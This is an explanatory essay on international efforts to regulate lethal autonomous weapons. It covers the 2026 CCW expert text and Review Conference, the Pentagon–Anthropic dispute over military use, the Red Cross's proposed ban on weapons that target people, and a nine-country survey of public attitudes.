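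The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. American officials have explained that the appropriate level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. An officer could therefore comply by judging the mission beforehand and letting the machine choose individual targets.

This is much closer to Heller's meaningful human certification than to meaningful human control. But Heller requires a weapon to comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would on the same mission, whereas the directive requires it to work as its designers intended, so a weapon could pass the American review without anyone measuring how soldiers perform.

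In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, came into public conflict over limits that Anthropic wanted to place on military use (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*). Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's models were not reliable enough for such weapons and lacked the judgement that professional soldiers show. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It said it did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company set the terms.

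Amodei objected to the weapons because he doubted the third premise, that machines will comply better. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, so better models could change his position. The reason the Pentagon gave in reply was about who may decide, and it would apply equally to a company that sold trucks. The Pentagon did not argue that soldiers are too frightened or tired to be trusted.

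### The experts' text on human judgement

The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a new rule.

In August 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned in a joint appeal that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". They called for negotiations on a binding treaty to begin at once. They had made a similar appeal three years earlier, and said that the gap between the technology and the rules had widened since then. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call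 for international rules* notes that they did not ask for a blanket ban.

The convention's group of governmental experts finished its work soon afterwards. It had met for thirty days over three years, and on 4 September it adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible agreement. The group's earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), defines these weapons much as the Pentagon does, but explicitly counts a weapon as autonomous even if a person set the target's parameters.

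The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained the final definition at the closing session, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. Under this definition, a weapon is autonomous if people choose only a class of targets and the weapon picks the individual objects within it. He distinguished this from an attack on a specific group that the planners have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. For example, the column of tanks now crossing a certain bridge would be a specific group, whereas any tank in the valley would be a class.

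Heller claims that whoever chooses the class of target has already made the decision to kill. The definition doesn't refute this claim, because it only settles which weapons the rules would cover. But under that definition, a certified weapon of the kind he defends could not be exempted from those rules on the ground that a person had chosen its targets.

At a preparatory meeting the following week, In den Bosch said the text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It also requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. He didn't call the control "meaningful", the word campaigners have used for years. UNODA's (2026) programme of side events for the session includes a discussion of the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

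States already disagree about what the remaining words require. Türkiye stated for the record that "control" and "human judgment" create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control at every stage of a weapon's use. On that reading, a state could accept the text and still launch a weapon that nobody supervises. Austria told the preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control.

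Russia used the fallibility argument's main claim at the same meeting. Its delegate said that autonomous weapons already offered big advantages for humanitarian law, though he gave no evidence for them in that statement, and that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions. He then called human control an important way to ensure the weapons comply with the law, and said each state should choose its own form of it. The two claims can both be true if people control the weapon before launch and the machine makes fewer mistakes than a person would afterwards. But someone who agreed with Heller that humans are the problem would be unlikely to offer human control as the safeguard without saying which decisions people should keep.

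### Who weakened the rule on reviewing targets?

An opinion piece on the website Formosa Deportiva alleges that lawyers sent by Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin worked together to weaken the experts' report, including a provision that required people to review targets developed by AI before a strike. It also says they limited the report to war and excluded repression, such as a government's use of autonomous weapons against protesters.

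Austria's statement supports part of this account. Its delegate complained that important paragraphs were no longer in the text, and that a few delegations had proposed many changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. He didn't name those delegations or say that the changes concerned the review of targets. This is good evidence that some states weakened the text late in the talks, but only the opinion piece links the Americans and Russians to this provision. The UN lists drafts from July and 3 September as well as the final report. Comparing them would show which words changed, but not who asked for the changes.

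A duty to review targets would achieve little if an officer could satisfy it in the 20 seconds that Israeli officers reportedly spent on each name from Lavender. The opinion piece argues that commanders should be held accountable when their officers approve targets carelessly.

Even a strict rule in this text might not have covered Lavender, which is AI targeting software, because the experts were discussing autonomous weapons. A government could therefore obey a new treaty on autonomous weapons while letting software make nearly all the important choices.

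### The Review Conference in November

Support for binding rules was broad before the conference opened. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a treaty. In October, 163 states called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee resolution, as the Red Cross noted in a statement quoted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the conference start negotiations.

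A proposal for binding rules on autonomous weapons failed at UN talks. About 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Reuters account in Khaama Press. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, adds that advocacy groups blamed the obstruction largely on Russia.

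The conference gave the experts two more years, and they may recommend that the result become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible. Austria had argued in September that another mandate limited to deliberation would not resolve the remaining issues.

A similar conference in December 2021 also ended with an agreement to keep talking. Adevărul's *„Roboţii ucigaşi”, motiv de ceartă între ţările din ONU*, a Romanian version of a Reuters report, says that the United States, Russia and India were among the states that doubted the need for a treaty then. It adds that the United States had previously stressed the weapons' possible benefits, such as precision. States have since agreed to develop an instrument, but not on what legal force it will have.

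The outcome of the treaty talks is poor evidence of how persuasive governments find the fallibility argument, because under a consensus rule the few states that oppose a treaty can block it without persuading anyone. Those states may believe in the possible humanitarian benefits of the weapons, or may simply want the weapons. Most states evidently don't think the possible benefits are a reason to go without binding rules.

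The UN human rights office warned that weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them, according to A News. A comparison of one army's soldiers with its machines leaves out this risk. Even if an army's weapon killed fewer civilians than its soldiers would, a gang that obtained a copy could remove the legal rules and keep the part that finds people. An assessment of whether the weapon saves lives overall must also count the people killed with such copies.

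### A ban on weapons that target people

For the experts' last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and those whose effects people can't predict. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A farmhouse becomes a lawful target if soldiers fire from it, but because it isn't military by nature, only a person could decide to attack it under this rule.

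The ICRC has held the main part of this position for years. In *Autonomous weapons* (2021), it told an earlier meeting that the ethical concern was most acute when the weapons target people. On 3 December 2026, less than two weeks after the Review Conference, it published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) on its law and policy blog. The post calls a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons urgent.

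Laurent Gisel, who heads the Red Cross unit on weapons and the conduct of hostilities, raised two objections to autonomous weapons in an interview with the news agency AFP, published in Boursorama's *Robots tueurs* (2026). The first is that they reduce a human being to data, so that a machine process decides who lives and who dies. Better software wouldn't answer this objection, because it is to delegating the decision at all. The second is that a soldier may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon but before it fires. Software might eventually solve this problem, and Heller thinks machines could learn to recognise the accepted signs of surrender.

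Supporters of the ban also have a precedent. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) compares such a ban to the one on anti-personnel mines. Gisel calls these mines an old form of autonomous weapon, since whoever lays one can't know whether a fighter or a civilian will step on it. But he says states banned them because they were indiscriminate. Heller is defending weapons that would discriminate better than soldiers do, so he can accept the ban on mines and still reject this one.

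The Red Cross and Heller disagree less in practice than their language suggests. Gisel sees limited risk to civilians when a ship's automatic defences shoot down missiles on the high seas. He worries more about weapons that search for enemy radars, because a radar may stand on a building that civilians also use. Heller is most hopeful about autonomous weapons in the air and at sea, and least hopeful about those in cities. For years to come, the ban would mostly forbid weapons that he would not certify anyway.

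Arkin would lose more, because he suggested using robots to clear rooms and deal with snipers, and both tasks involve targeting people. The ban would also remain in force even if machines later became much better than soldiers at sparing civilians. Supporters who rely on Gisel's first reason would welcome that, but those who rely only on the second could ask for a clause requiring states to review the ban every ten years or so.

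### What people in nine countries accept

Governments and campaigners both claim to speak for the public. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for Jungherr and colleagues, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The uses differed in whether they were lethal and how much autonomy the AI had.

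| | AI supports decisions | A person stays in the loop | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lethal | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifying possible targets for later air strikes | Suggesting ways to attack during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

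In every country, people rated the lethal uses lower on average than the others, and the fully autonomous lethal system lowest of all. That system's average score fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. These averages make it hard to claim that these publics reject autonomous weapons outright. They don't prove that majorities approve, since strong supporters can raise an average above the midpoint even when more people are mildly opposed.

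The question was also mild. It described a defence system that destroys "enemy units", which gave respondents no reason to think about a farmer or a child. Jungherr and colleagues expect a question about an offensive weapon to show a stronger link between moral objections and opposition.

Respondents also said whether they agreed with three moral statements, for example that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. Agreement had almost no connection with support for the six military uses of AI taken together (a standardised coefficient of −0.02), but it was linked to lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system (−0.17). Many people evidently apply the moral rule to the lethal autonomous systems it was made for, and not to military AI in general.

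Other attitudes predicted support better. The best predictor was the belief that AI is good for society, even for the autonomous lethal system (0.74). For all six uses together, each extra point on the seven-point scale of AI's benefits went with 0.45 points more support, and each extra point on a scale of willingness to use military force went with 0.17. People who saw greater dangers in AI were slightly more in favour of military uses. They may fear that rival states will get the technology first or just think that AI is important, but the survey can't distinguish these explanations.

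Differences between countries explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in support. Support was higher in China and Taiwan. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive. The last result suggests that a threat can make people more willing to accept these weapons, although a single survey can't prove that distrust is the cause.

### Would people accept a weapon that made fewer mistakes?

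The nine-country survey can't resolve this question because it didn't vary how well the weapons performed. Stop Killer Robots cites a different global survey, in which opponents' most common reason was that autonomous weapons would "cross a moral line, because machines should not be allowed to kill". But people who chose that reason may also have assumed that the machines would hit the wrong people.

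In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz ran two survey experiments on Americans. Earlier polls that gave no context had found wide opposition to autonomous weapons. Horowitz varied the circumstances and found that people became much more willing to use the weapons if this would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries or armed groups were doing so. Much of the opposition therefore depended on the situation, but the experiments tested the appeal of protecting the respondents' own soldiers, not foreign civilians. Jungherr and colleagues cite later work by Horowitz and Maxey, who found that some people object on principle and others because of the results they expect.

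Researchers could measure the two groups by describing the same strike to everyone and randomly varying who controls the missile and how often it hits the wrong people. Suppose that 60 per cent of respondents reject the autonomous weapon when it makes as many mistakes as a human crew, and 35 per cent reject it when it makes half as many. Then the objections of 25 per cent would depend on the error rate. The remaining 35 per cent would include people who object on principle and some who don't believe the figures, so the researchers would have to ask respondents what error rate they actually expected.

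### Public conscience and its limits

Opinion polls have some legal relevance because of the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899 and has a version in the First Additional Protocol. Under the clause, civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers are still protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so critics say the clause applies to them.

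Lawyers disagree about what the Martens Clause does. Some think it only reminds states that older law still applies when the treaties are silent, or helps courts interpret unclear rules. Others think it makes a weapon unlawful simply because the weapon offends the public conscience. The International Court of Justice considered the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons and did not conclude that those weapons are unlawful in every circumstance. Since many people find nuclear weapons abhorrent, the stronger reading will be hard to establish for autonomous weapons.

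Even on the strong reading, conscience is more than a first reaction to a poll question. Human Rights Watch offers the kind of reason the clause seems to call for, one that people can examine and accept or reject. It argues that machines could not respect human dignity even if they protected human life adequately, because they can't appreciate what a life is worth or what its loss means. A score of 3.89 doesn't show whether the British respondents had considered that argument.

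The survey gives some reason to doubt that they had. Its measure of AI's benefits included whether AI would help the economy grow and help political parties communicate with voters. Neither is relevant to whether a machine should decide to kill someone, yet the measure predicted people's answers better than their moral views did. Majorities have also been wrong about grave moral questions, including slavery. Opinion matters more directly to Sparrow's argument, since he thinks that what counts as respect for an enemy depends partly on convention. But he needs to know what people think using such a weapon expresses, not how appropriate they find it.

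The survey also left out Ukraine and other countries at war. People there have more reason than respondents in countries at peace to think carefully about whether a soldier or a machine should make the decision, and they might be more or less willing to leave it to a machine. A poll in Ukraine would still leave out Russian conscripts and civilians in occupied towns, whom the weapons might target.
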